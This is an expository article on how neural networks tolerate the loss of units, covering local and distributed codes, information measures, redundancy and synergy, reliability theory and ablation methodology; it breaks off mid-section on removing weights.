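# Fault tolerance of distributed neural codes: what happens to a feature's information when its most informative unit is removed

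## Units, features and distributed codes

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working after it loses some of its parts. Artificial and biological neural networks often have this ability even though nobody designed them to have it. The usual explanation is that they spread each piece of information over many elements.

To test for such spreading, researchers take a trained network and a property of its input, such as whether a film review is favorable. They record the activity of every element in one layer while the network processes a few thousand reviews, and rank the elements by how well each one alone predicts the property. They then remove the top-ranked element and measure how well the others together predict it. In a layer of 1,000 elements, for example, the best one might classify 85% of reviews correctly, and all 1,000 together 92%. Without the best one, the remaining 999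 might still reach 91%. Losses in real experiments are often about that small, and many researchers have concluded from them that the network has no special place for the property. That inference is weaker than it looks, and explaining why requires a few terms.

A *unit* is one element of a layer, either a neuron, whose activity is a single number, or a channel of a convolutional network, whose activity is a map. A convolutional network scans an image with many small filters and produces one map of responses for each. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) also uses "unit" for both. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network's activity may carry, such as sentiment, object class or location. A *readout* is anything that turns a layer's activity into an answer about the feature, such as the network's own later layers or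 a *probe*, a simple classifier that the researcher trains to predict the feature from the activity. To *ablate* a unit is to remove its influence, for example by holding its activity at zero. The *residual accuracy* is the accuracy left after ablation, and it is meaningful only in comparison with the intact accuracy and the accuracy of guessing. In the example, the residual accuracy is 91%, the intact accuracy is 92%, and guessing would give 50% if half the reviews are favorable.

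### Local, sparse and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the standard definitions. In a *local* code, each entity has its own unit. In a *distributed* code, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. In a *sparse* code, which lies between the two, only a few units are active for any one input, but inputs may share them. The table shows four inputs in each kind of code, with one digit per unit (1 for on, 0 for off).

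| Input | Local code | Sparse code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| dog | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| car | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| bus | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 1 |

No single unit of the distributed code identifies the cat, since each is on for two of the four inputs. The four patterns still differ after any one unit is removed, because the code uses six units where two would be enough. A two-unit code (11, 10, 01, 00) is just as distributed, but losing either unit leaves two pairs of inputs with identical patterns. A local code with a spare cat unit can lose one cat unit and still identify the cat, while remaining local. Either kind of code can be protected by *redundancy*, meaning that more than one unit or group of units supplies the same information.

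Hinton and colleagues were arguing mainly for efficiency. A unit that is on for half of all inputs can convey 1 bit, while a unit that is on for one input in a hundred conveys about 0.08, so a local code with many entities leaves most of its capacity unused. Their main illustration is *coarse coding*. Suppose 100 units must encode the position of a dot in a square. If each unit covers its own small tile, a dot that crosses the square passes through only 10 distinguishable positions. In general, for a space of *k* dimensions, the accuracy of such a code grows as the *k*th root of the number of units. If each of *n* units instead covers a large circular zone of radius *r*, and the zones overlap, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and the number of crossings is proportional to *nr*^(*k*−1). Larger zones therefore make the code more accurate, provided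 that few dots are present at once; when many are close together, their patterns become hard to tell apart. Losing a unit removes one set of edges, so some neighboring positions become indistinguishable, but other units still cover every part of the square.

The same chapter describes an early version of the removal experiment. The network had 30 input units for letters in specific positions, 20 intermediate units and 30 output units for elements of meaning. It learned to match 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings, and each intermediate unit helped represent many words. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. With one intermediate unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, typically spread over several words. Cognitive scientists came to call this gradual decline *graceful degradation*. A network with one intermediate unit per word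 would have lost one word completely, making about 500 errors if the tests covered the words evenly.

The result is suggestive, but it concerns a toy network, and the missing unit could be any intermediate unit rather than one chosen for ranking first. Part of the tolerance also came from the readout rather than the intermediate code, because connections among the output units pulled a damaged pattern toward the nearest familiar meaning. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network settled exactly on the meaning of another word.

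### Which unit is the most informative?

The most direct measure is *single-unit decoding accuracy*: give a classifier the activity of one unit and nothing else, and count how often it picks the right class. *Mutual information* instead measures, in bits, how far knowledge of a unit's activity *a* reduces uncertainty about the feature *f*:

$$I(F;A)=\sum_{f,a} p(f,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(f,a)}{p(f)\,p(a)}$$

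It is zero when activity and feature are independent, and it cannot exceed 2 bits for four equally common classes. Morcos and colleagues adapted a third measure from neuroscience, the *class selectivity index*:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's highest mean activity for any class, and μ_−max is its mean activity across all the other classes. For a channel, activity is first averaged over the whole map. If activity is never negative, the index ranges from 0 for a unit with the same mean activity for every class to 1 for a unit active for only one class.

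These measures can disagree even in a small example where the four inputs are equally common and the units have no noise. The first two rows below show the first units of the local and distributed codes from the earlier table, and the last row shows a unit with graded activity.

| Activity for cat, dog, car, bus | Selectivity | Mutual information | Best four-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 bits | 50% |
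| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 50% |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.17 | 2.00 bits | 100% |

The selectivity index ranks the pure cat unit first and the graded unit last, while mutual information reverses the order. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. The lack of noise in the example inflates the graded unit's mutual information, since real activity fluctuates and would blur its four levels. (Hinton and colleagues kept to on-off units partly because a single activity level of unlimited precision could hold unlimited information.) But the two measures also disagree in trained networks. When Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity during training, the units had lower class selectivity and higher mutual information than units in networks trained without it.

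The ranking also depends on how one defines the feature. If the feature is only whether the input is a cat, the pure cat unit allows 100% accuracy. The unit that is on for cats and dogs allows 75%, the same as always answering "no", although it still carries 0.31 bits about the feature.

Another way to rank units is to train a probe on all of them at once and treat the unit with the largest weight as the most informative. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, point out that the order depends on the penalty used to keep the weights small. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, tends to pick out a few specialized units and set most other weights to zero. An L2 penalty, on the sum of their squares, spreads weight over units that vary together, so two exact copies of an excellent unit each get half the weight and may both rank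 below a mediocre unit that has no copy. The order also depends on each unit's scale, because a unit with a narrow range of activity needs a large weight to have any effect. Sajjad and colleagues therefore recommend standardizing activities before training the probe.

A unit with a large weight may not even be informative by itself. For example, one unit's activity might be the feature plus random noise, and another's might be the noise alone. A probe that subtracts the second from the first recovers the feature exactly and gives both units weights of the same size, but a probe that reads only the second unit does no better than chance. This is an example of *synergy*, information that several units provide only together. A researcher who removes "the most informative unit" therefore has to specify the measure used. The unit that ranks first on one measure may rank below others on a different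 measure, and if those better units remain, a small loss is to be expected.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units in trained networks can't be described as simply as the cat unit and the bus unit. A *polysemantic* unit responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been *superposition*, which Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe as a linear overlay of concepts. It builds on the idea, set out in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, that a network represents a feature as a *direction*, a weighted combination of units. If a network has more features than units, these directions can overlap. Two units, for instance, can hold three features if the directions are (1, 0),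 (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The features interfere with each other, but a readout that ignores negative values can tell them apart as long as only one is present at a time. Ablating the first unit erases the feature along (1, 0), while the other two keep three quarters of their strength, so superposition does not guarantee that every feature survives the loss of one unit.

In 2026, researchers disputed how common polysemantic units are in language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the directions found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to untangle superposition. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. It rejects superposition as the explanation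 for InceptionV1 and estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that this defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reached a more cautious conclusion, finding that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant mode but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

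Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron raises the probability of the word "John" in both cases.

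For fault tolerance, it matters more that a readable unit may not be indispensable. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but that it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Sparse codes also use more than a handful of units in absolute terms. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token, roughly a word or part of one, for their predictions to stay almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the necessary share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

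### Three questions for one experiment

Removing a unit can test three separate things: whether the information is still present, whether the old readout can still recover it, and whether the network still behaves correctly. The results can differ even for the local code in the first table. Removing its cat unit changes the pattern for a cat to 0 0 0 0. No other input produces that pattern, so the layer still distinguishes all four inputs and no information is lost.

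A *fixed probe*, which the researcher leaves unchanged after the ablation, may still fail. If it outputs "cat" only when the cat unit is on, it will never output "cat" once that unit is removed. A *retrained probe*, which the researcher fits to the remaining units, can output "cat" when those units are all off and score 100%. The same ablation can therefore appear to severely damage the layer or leave it intact, depending on the probe.

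How the network behaves without the cat unit is a separate question. Its later layers, like the fixed probe, were trained while the unit was working, and they may fail without it. But they may also receive the same information by a route that bypasses the layer, or they may never have used the unit. Sajjad and colleagues separate methods that find where a network encodes a concept from methods that find which units its predictions depend on. The results can differ greatly. In the image classifiers of Morcos and colleagues, neither class selectivity nor mutual information was a good guide to how much damage a unit's ablation did. A unit can therefore rank first for a feature and contribute almost nothing to the output. In that case, unchanged behavior after its removal is no evidence that other units carry the feature.

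## What theory predicts when the best unit is lost

The most informative unit in a layer can be almost superfluous, because the other units may supply the same information. The chain rule of information theory makes this exact. Let *F* be the feature, *A* the activity of the unit in question and *B* the activity of all the other units in the layer. Then

$$I(F;A,B)=I(F;B)+I(F;A\mid B)$$

The last term is the unit's *conditional information*, which is what an observer who already knows the activity of every other unit would still learn about the feature from this one. Removing the unit leaves *I*(*F*;*B*), so the loss equals the conditional information. Single-unit measures such as decoding accuracy and mutual information instead concern *I*(*F*;*A*), which is what an observer who knows nothing else would learn from the unit. A unit can rank first on *I*(*F*;*A*) and have no conditional information,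 or have a great deal of it despite being uninformative on its own.

### A code of sixteen units

Suppose that a layer has to distinguish two equally common classes, such as favorable and unfavorable reviews. Each unit has a different mean activity for each class, plus independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The distance between a unit's two means is its *separation*, *d′*. The best possible readout weights each unit by its separation and adds up the results. Its squared separation is then the sum of the units' squared separations, and its accuracy follows from the total:

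$$d'^2=\sum_i d_i'^2,\qquad \text{accuracy}=\Phi(d'/2)$$

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For example, one unit might have a separation of 2 and fifteen others a separation of 0.5 each.

| Units available | Squared separation | Accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 7.75 | 91.8% | 0.711 bits |
| Best unit only | 4.00 | 84.1% | 0.486 bits |
| The other fifteen | 3.75 | 83.4% | 0.465 bits |

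The best unit is far ahead of its neighbors, each of which reaches only 60% alone. It also accounts for more than half of the squared separation. Yet losing it costs about 8 points of accuracy, although alone it does 34 points better than guessing. In bits, the loss is 0.711 − 0.465 = 0.246, about half of what the unit carries by itself. (These figures assume a readout fitted to the remaining units; an unchanged readout does equally well only if the researcher holds the missing unit midway between its two class means.)

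The size of the drop also depends on how easy the feature is to decode. If all sixteen separations double, the best unit still accounts for 52% of the squared separation, but removing it lowers accuracy only from 99.7% to 97.4%. The accuracy curve flattens near 100%, so an easy feature looks fault-tolerant even when one unit provides half of the squared separation.

Removing a unit can even lose information without changing accuracy. Suppose one on-off unit gives the right class 90% of the time and another, with independent errors, 70% of the time. When they disagree, the best guess is always to follow the better unit, so the pair is right 90% of the time, the same as the better unit alone. Removing the weaker unit therefore changes no answers, but it loses information about how likely each answer is to be right, which is about 95% when the units agree and 79% when they disagree.

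### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Where did the other half of the best unit's information go? Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a method for answering such questions, *partial information decomposition*. For two sources, here the unit and all the others together, it divides the total into four parts: redundant information, synergistic information and, for each source, information that is unique to it. The unit's own information and the loss from its removal then overlap in just one part:

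$$I(F;A)=\text{redundant}+\text{unique to the unit}$$

$$I(F;A\mid B)=\text{unique to the unit}+\text{synergistic}$$

Redundancy raises a unit's rank but not the information lost when it is removed, while synergy increases that loss without raising the rank. In the sixteen-unit code, the best unit's own information (0.486 bits) exceeds the loss (0.246 bits) by 0.240 bits, which is the surplus of redundancy over synergy.

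The surplus is easier to find than its two components. Shannon's theory supplies only three measurable quantities (the information in the unit, in the others and in everything together) for determining four parts, so one part needs its own definition. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each outcome of the feature, the smallest amount of information that any source provides about that outcome, and averaging over outcomes. In the sixteen-unit code the two classes are mirror images, so the redundancy is the smaller of the best unit's 0.486 bits and the others' 0.465 bits. Only 0.021 bits are then unique to the best unit, and the other 0.225 bits of the loss are synergy. A definition that gave zero synergy here would instead make 0.240 bits redundant and 0.246 unique, but the loss would still be 0.246 bits.

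Williams and Beer's definition gives an odder result for the two-unit code from the previous section (11, 10, 01 and 00 for cat, dog, car and bus). Each unit provides 1 bit about every outcome, so by this definition 1 bit is redundant, 1 bit is synergistic and none is unique. Most people would call each unit's information unique, because the first unit separates cats and dogs from vehicles and the second separates cats and cars from dogs and buses. Again, losing either unit removes 1 bit, however the information is classified.

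Critics soon proposed replacements. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the original measure did not capture redundancy fully satisfactorily. In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) studied a definition based on decision theory and showed that it cannot be extended to more sources without allowing negative parts. *On extractable shared information* (2017) noted that Williams and Beer's axioms put only crude bounds on the parts. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information* (2016) noted that the framework is more widely accepted than any one measure. A claim that a network holds "60% of the information redundantly" therefore needs a definition of redundancy, whereas a claim about the loss from an ablation does not.

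### Copies and parity

Fault tolerance depends little on how distributed a code is, as two extreme codes show. The first is a local code with a spare, like the one with two cat units in the previous section. Its two units are exact copies, and either one alone is enough to classify a two-class feature without error. All of the information is redundant, so none is lost when either unit is removed.

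In the second code, each of the two units is on half the time, independently of the other, and the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. This is a *parity* code, also known as exclusive-or. Each unit alone is at chance, because the class is equally likely to be either one whether the unit is on or off. Both together identify it perfectly. All of the information lies in the joint pattern, which is about as far from a dedicated unit as a code can get, and losing either unit destroys everything. (A single-unit ranking would also find no best unit to remove.)

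*Interaction information*, an older statistic, can't distinguish synergistic from redundant codes once there are more than two units. For two units, it equals synergy minus redundancy, so a code with equal amounts of both scores zero. For three, Williams and Beer showed that it is +1 bit both when the class is the parity of the units and when every unit is a copy of the class. Removing one unit loses all the information about the class in the first case and none in the second.

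Trained networks often contain some redundancy of this kind. The language model BERT represents each word at its fourth layer with 768 numbers. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, split these numbers into two halves and estimated how much information each half, and the whole, carried about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. In the original model, the first half carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second 2.6 and the whole 2.7. Removing the entire first half would therefore lose about 0.1 nats, and removing the second would lose about 0.5. In a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, the losses were about 0 and 0.1.

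These differences are rough. The standard deviations across five runs were as high as 0.2, and the method estimates a lower bound on each quantity, so the difference between two estimates could be too high or too low. The result also doesn't determine the kind of code. Each half might contain a dedicated unit for depth or a pattern over hundreds of units.

### Correlated noise

The sixteen-unit example assumed that each unit's noise was independent of the others'. Units in the same layer receive much of the same input, so their fluctuations tend to be correlated, and the squared separations then no longer add. For *n* units with the same separation *d* and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the total is

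$$d'^2=\frac{n\,d^2}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten independent units, each with a separation of 1, reach 94.3% accuracy, and nine reach 93.3%. At a correlation of 0.2, ten units reach only 82.8% and nine reach 82.4%. Correlation therefore lowers accuracy but makes the code appear more fault-tolerant, since the loss from removing a unit shrinks from 1.0 point to 0.4. At a correlation of 1 the units are identical, and one does as well as ten, at 69.1%. At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of units would not get beyond about 87%, because averaging cannot remove the noise they share.

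Correlation can also make a unit more valuable than its accuracy alone would suggest. Suppose one unit has a separation of 2, another has a separation of 0, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. As in the previous section's example of synergy, the second unit is useful only for subtracting noise from the first, which here raises accuracy from 84.1% to 95.2%. Now add an exact copy of the first unit. The two copies tie for first place in any single-unit ranking, but removing one of them has no effect, whereas removing the second unit, which ranks last, lowers accuracy by 11 points. An experiment that removes only the top-ranked unit can therefore miss the unit whose loss lowers accuracy most.

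### Reliability theory

Engineers had worked on the loss of components long before anyone trained a large network. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that each misfire with a small probability ε. His first answer was to run three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies err independently, the vote is wrong with probability

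$$\eta^*=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3)$$

where ε is now the chance that the voting component itself misfires. With a perfect voter, an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%. With a voter that misfires one time in six or more, repeated voting makes matters worse, and the output drifts toward a coin toss. To protect an arbitrary circuit this way, von Neumann's proof required an ε below 0.73%, and the number of components roughly tripled with each further step in the longest chain of components, which he considered impractical.

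Von Neumann also described *multiplexing*, in which a bundle of many lines carries each message and a large majority of the lines determines its value. If ε is small enough, enlarging the bundle can make the chance of failure arbitrarily small, because a few faults cannot overturn the majority. McCulloch, whose work on nerve nets von Neumann had used, later recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because acceptable reliability required better neurons than real brains could be expected to have.

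Both designs get their reliability from replication, and neither needs a distributed code in Hinton's sense. If the readout is a single component, the machine can't be more reliable than that component, however many copies feed into it. The vote also helps much less if the copies tend to fail together, which is the problem of correlated noise again.

Von Neumann's components misfire at random and only for a moment. An ablation experiment is harsher, since the researcher chooses the unit and the damage lasts. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, covered this worst case for networks that receive no further training. Suppose that a network with one hidden layer approximates some target to within an error of ε′, while its users can accept an error of ε. (This ε is a margin of accuracy, unlike von Neumann's.) If no unit's activity exceeds 1, and no weight from the hidden layer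 to the output is larger than *w*, then silencing one unit moves the output by at most *w*. The network can therefore lose any *N* units as long as

$$N\le\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}{w}$$

For example, a network with an error of 0.02, a permitted error of 0.10 and a largest weight of 0.03 can lose any two units. If the largest weight is 0.10, the bound doesn't guarantee that the network can lose even one. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui proved that the bound is tight, because an adversary could silence the units with the largest weights on an input for which they are all fully active. They also noted that a network with the minimum number of units for its task can't lose any and still perform it. Fault tolerance requires spare accuracy, and with smaller weights a network can lose more units for the same spare accuracy. The bound doesn't depend on what each unit represents.

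The bound loosens quickly in deeper networks because each later layer can multiply the error by the number of its working units, its largest weight and the steepness of its activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its activity). El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, derived a related bound on the expected error, which also depends exponentially on the depth of the layer where the failure occurs.

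Random failures are usually milder than the loss of the best unit. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) compares two simple networks whose *n* inputs all equal 1 and each fail with a small probability *p*. One network outputs the average of its inputs, and the other outputs only the first input. The average error has size *p* in both, but the variance of the error is about *p*/*n* in the averaging network and about *p* in the other. With 1,000 inputs and a failure rate of 0.1%, the averaging network typically loses about a thousandth of its output, while the other has a 0.1% chance of losing its entire output and otherwise loses nothing.

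This is a good reason to remove the top-ranked unit instead of a random one. A random removal would hit the second network's only important input once in a thousand tries, and the other 999 would suggest perfect fault tolerance. Real networks fall between these extremes, and training can change where they fall. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno et al., 2026) reports that a different learning rule made a network use its units more evenly and tolerate deletions better.

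### How many units does it take?

If surviving accuracy doesn't measure distribution, something else has to. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, proposed *representational complexity*, the average number of units that one must observe together to obtain a piece of information about the feature. They first use partial information decomposition to split the layer's information into parts Π. Each part gets a number *m*, the size of the smallest group of units that provides it. If a part is available either from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 together, for example, *m* is 1. The complexity is the average of *m*, weighted by the size of each part:

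$$C=\frac{1}{I(F;X)}\sum_{\alpha}\Pi_\alpha\,m(\alpha)$$

Here *X* is the activity of the whole layer and α indexes the parts. *C* is 1 if all the information is available from single units, and equals the number of units if none is available without all of them. The first four values of *C* in the table come from Ehrlich and colleagues, and the last two follow from the definition. The accuracies are the best any readout could achieve for noise-free codes with equally common classes.

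| Code | *C* | Accuracy, all units | Accuracy, best unit lost | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per class, four classes | 1 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Two binary digits, two copies of each, four classes | 1.21 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Four binary digits, sixteen classes | 1.67 | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| Parity of two units with eight activity levels | 1.89 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Two exact copies, two classes | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
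| One informative unit and one idle unit, two classes | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The third code scores only 1.67, although it takes all four units to identify a class, because smaller groups already provide much of the information. The last two rows have the same complexity but opposite fault tolerance, because *C* measures how many units are needed at a time and does not count the alternatives available if one is lost.

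Ehrlich and colleagues applied the measure to small image classifiers whose units could take only a few activity levels, since otherwise the mutual information would not have been meaningful. One network recognized handwritten digits and the other sorted small photographs into ten classes. In both networks, complexity fell during training, so the class became easier to read from single units. Complexity was also lower in later layers, and in the photograph network it ended close to 1. Having one output unit per class does not fully explain these results, because when they trained the digit network to output a binary code with a complexity of 1.46, the complexity of its hidden layers still fell below that value.

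It is hard to know how far this holds for larger networks. The number of parts grows from 7,579 for five units to more than 7.8 million for six, so Ehrlich and colleagues could fully analyze only layers of five units. Merging units into groups of *d* gives a lower bound on *C* and an upper bound *d* times as high. For a layer of 1,000 units merged into five groups, the upper bound would be 200 times the lower one. The results also depend on the measure. Ehrlich and colleagues used the shared-exclusions definition of redundancy, which *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) later extended to continuous activity. When they tried a different measure that is easier to compute for large layers, complexity stayed higher and no longer fell from layer to layer.

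A second statistic, suggested for future work, may be more useful for studying fault tolerance. It is the average number of separate sources, whether single units or groups, from which each piece of information is available. It would be 2 for a pair of exact copies and 1 for an informative unit with an idle neighbor.

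## How a unit is removed and what is measured afterwards

The losses in the last section follow from formulas because each example fixes the statistics of every unit. For a trained network, a researcher has to estimate the loss from a limited set of inputs, and the estimate depends on several decisions that have nothing to do with the network's code. A careful experiment goes roughly like this:

1. Collect labeled inputs from outside the network's training data, and split them into a ranking set and a test set.
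2. On the ranking set, score each unit alone, put the units in order, train any probes, and calculate the value that will replace the top unit's activity.
3. On the test set, measure accuracy with the layer intact.
4. Ablate the top unit and measure accuracy again on the same test inputs.
5. Ablate randomly chosen units from the same layer for comparison, and work out what guessing would score.
6. Repeat everything for several networks trained from different random starting weights, or *seeds*.

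Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used nearly this design on small image classifiers. They ranked neurons on one set of images, measured errors on another, compared the results with random removals, and averaged over 50 networks for each of two tasks and 35 for a third. Averaging over many networks matters because each has only one top-ranked unit, and a network trained from another seed may distribute information among its units differently. Random removals show whether removing the top unit does more damage than removing a typical one. In the sixteen-unit code, removing the best unit lowers accuracy by about 8 points, while removing any other lowers it by about 0.3.

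### Why the test needs its own data

Suppose that a layer has 1,000 units and none of them carries information about whether a review is favorable. Each unit would classify about 50 of 100 reviews correctly, but the highest-scoring unit would typically get about 66 right by chance. A researcher who relied on that score would report that the unit is informative and that removing it makes no difference, which looks exactly like redundancy. On new reviews, the same unit would score about 50%.

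When some units are informative, the bias is smaller but in the same direction. The selected unit's high accuracy is partly luck, so the gap between its accuracy alone and the loss caused by removing it looks too wide. Ranking units by the loss their removal causes makes the gap look too narrow, because the largest measured loss is probably partly due to chance.

Probes also need separate data because a linear probe on 999 units can fit almost any 1,000 inputs perfectly, whatever their labels, so its accuracy on its training data could be 100% both before and after an ablation. Morcos and colleagues measured class selectivity and ablation damage on the same test images, but this matters less because they looked for a correlation across all units instead of selecting the top-scoring one.

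### What replaces the unit's activity

Later layers still need a value in place of the removed unit's activity, and the choice of value can affect the results more than the lost information does. The most common choices are zero, the unit's mean activity, and its activity on another input, which is known as *resampling*.

In the sixteen-unit code, let each unit's mean activity be 0 for unfavorable reviews and its separation, *d′*, for favorable ones. The readout multiplies each unit's activity by its *d′*, sums the results and classifies the review as favorable if the total exceeds 3.875, halfway between the class averages of 0 and 7.75. Clamping the best unit to zero lowers the average total for favorable reviews to 3.75, just below the threshold. The readout then classifies 98% of unfavorable reviews correctly but only 47% of favorable ones. Clamping the unit to 1 instead, midway between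 its class means, adds 2 to every total and removes the bias.

| Best unit's activity | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, refitted readout |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Clamped to zero | 72.6% | 83.4% |
| Clamped to the midpoint | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Resampled from a random review | 70.0% | 83.4% |

The other fifteen units carry 0.465 bits in all three ablations, and only the readout's outputs differ. Resampling does worst because half the time it supplies activity from a review of the wrong class. If the best unit's class means were −1 and 1 (with the threshold moved to match), zero would be their midpoint, and setting the unit to zero would do no extra harm.

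Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement value makes later layers respond as if to a different input, or in a way that no training input produced. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. In the sixteen-unit code that constant is the midpoint, so about 8 of the 19 points lost by clamping to zero are due to deletion and about 11 to spoofing.

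They tested the method on the language model GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss with the best constant was only 11% of the loss with zero, 33% of that with the mean and 18% of that with resampling. The components were whole attention heads and processing blocks, so the percentages may differ for single neurons, but most of the damage that the standard methods attributed to a missing component came from the replacement value. Finding the best constant involves a small amount of fitting (with a linear readout, it is equivalent to moving the threshold), so it should also be done on the ranking set.

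A narrower method replaces a component's activity with its activity on a matched input, such as the sentence above with different names. The later layers then receive a plausible value, but the ablation removes only the information that depends on the names. This is useful for studying one feature, but it does not remove everything the unit carries.

### Is zero gentler than the mean?

Whether clamping a unit to its mean does more damage than clamping it to zero varies between kinds of network. In convolutional networks trained on small photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that clamping channels to their mean maps did significantly more damage than clamping them to zero, and they used zero in all their other experiments. A likely reason is that these networks set negative activity to zero, so many channels are often at zero anyway. A mean map averages the responses to thousands of images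 and may not resemble the response to any of them. Amjad and colleagues also mainly used zero, but in their fully connected networks the mean did slightly less damage in a few cases.

In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, replacing a component's output with zero is generally considered worse than replacing it with its mean. Every component adds its output to a shared *residual stream*, from which later components take their input. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can push relevant ones outside their normal range, because it removes a constant contribution that was present throughout training. Using the mean preserves that contribution.

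Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared the methods in four transformers. They also tried replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value, its *peak*. OPT and Mistral predict the next token, RoBERTa fills in missing tokens, and ViT classifies images. The table gives accuracy after they ablated a random half of the neurons in the attention layers.

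| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% | 16.1–24.8% | 39.3% |

Replacing activity with zero or with the mean gives similar results because most of these neurons have activity spread roughly evenly around zero. In OPT, the gap of 0.6 points is well within the variation among the three random selections of neurons. Some of the very large loss from resampling probably reflects the strangeness of the inputs that supplied the substitute activity, which were random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. The ranking of the methods isn't stable. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, replacement with zero left 11.2%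 accuracy and replacement with the peak left only 6.4%. These losses come from removing half or more of the neurons at random, so we can't infer from them how much the choice of replacement would matter for one top-ranked unit.

No constant is neutral in every network, so in practice it helps to try more than one. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models that relied on zero ablation, repeated its main experiments with mean ablation.

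### Removing activity or removing weights

A researcher can also disable a unit by deleting its connections, as engineers do when they prune a network to make it smaller. The result depends on which connections go. A neuron's activity is

$$a=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_p w_p x_p\Big)$$

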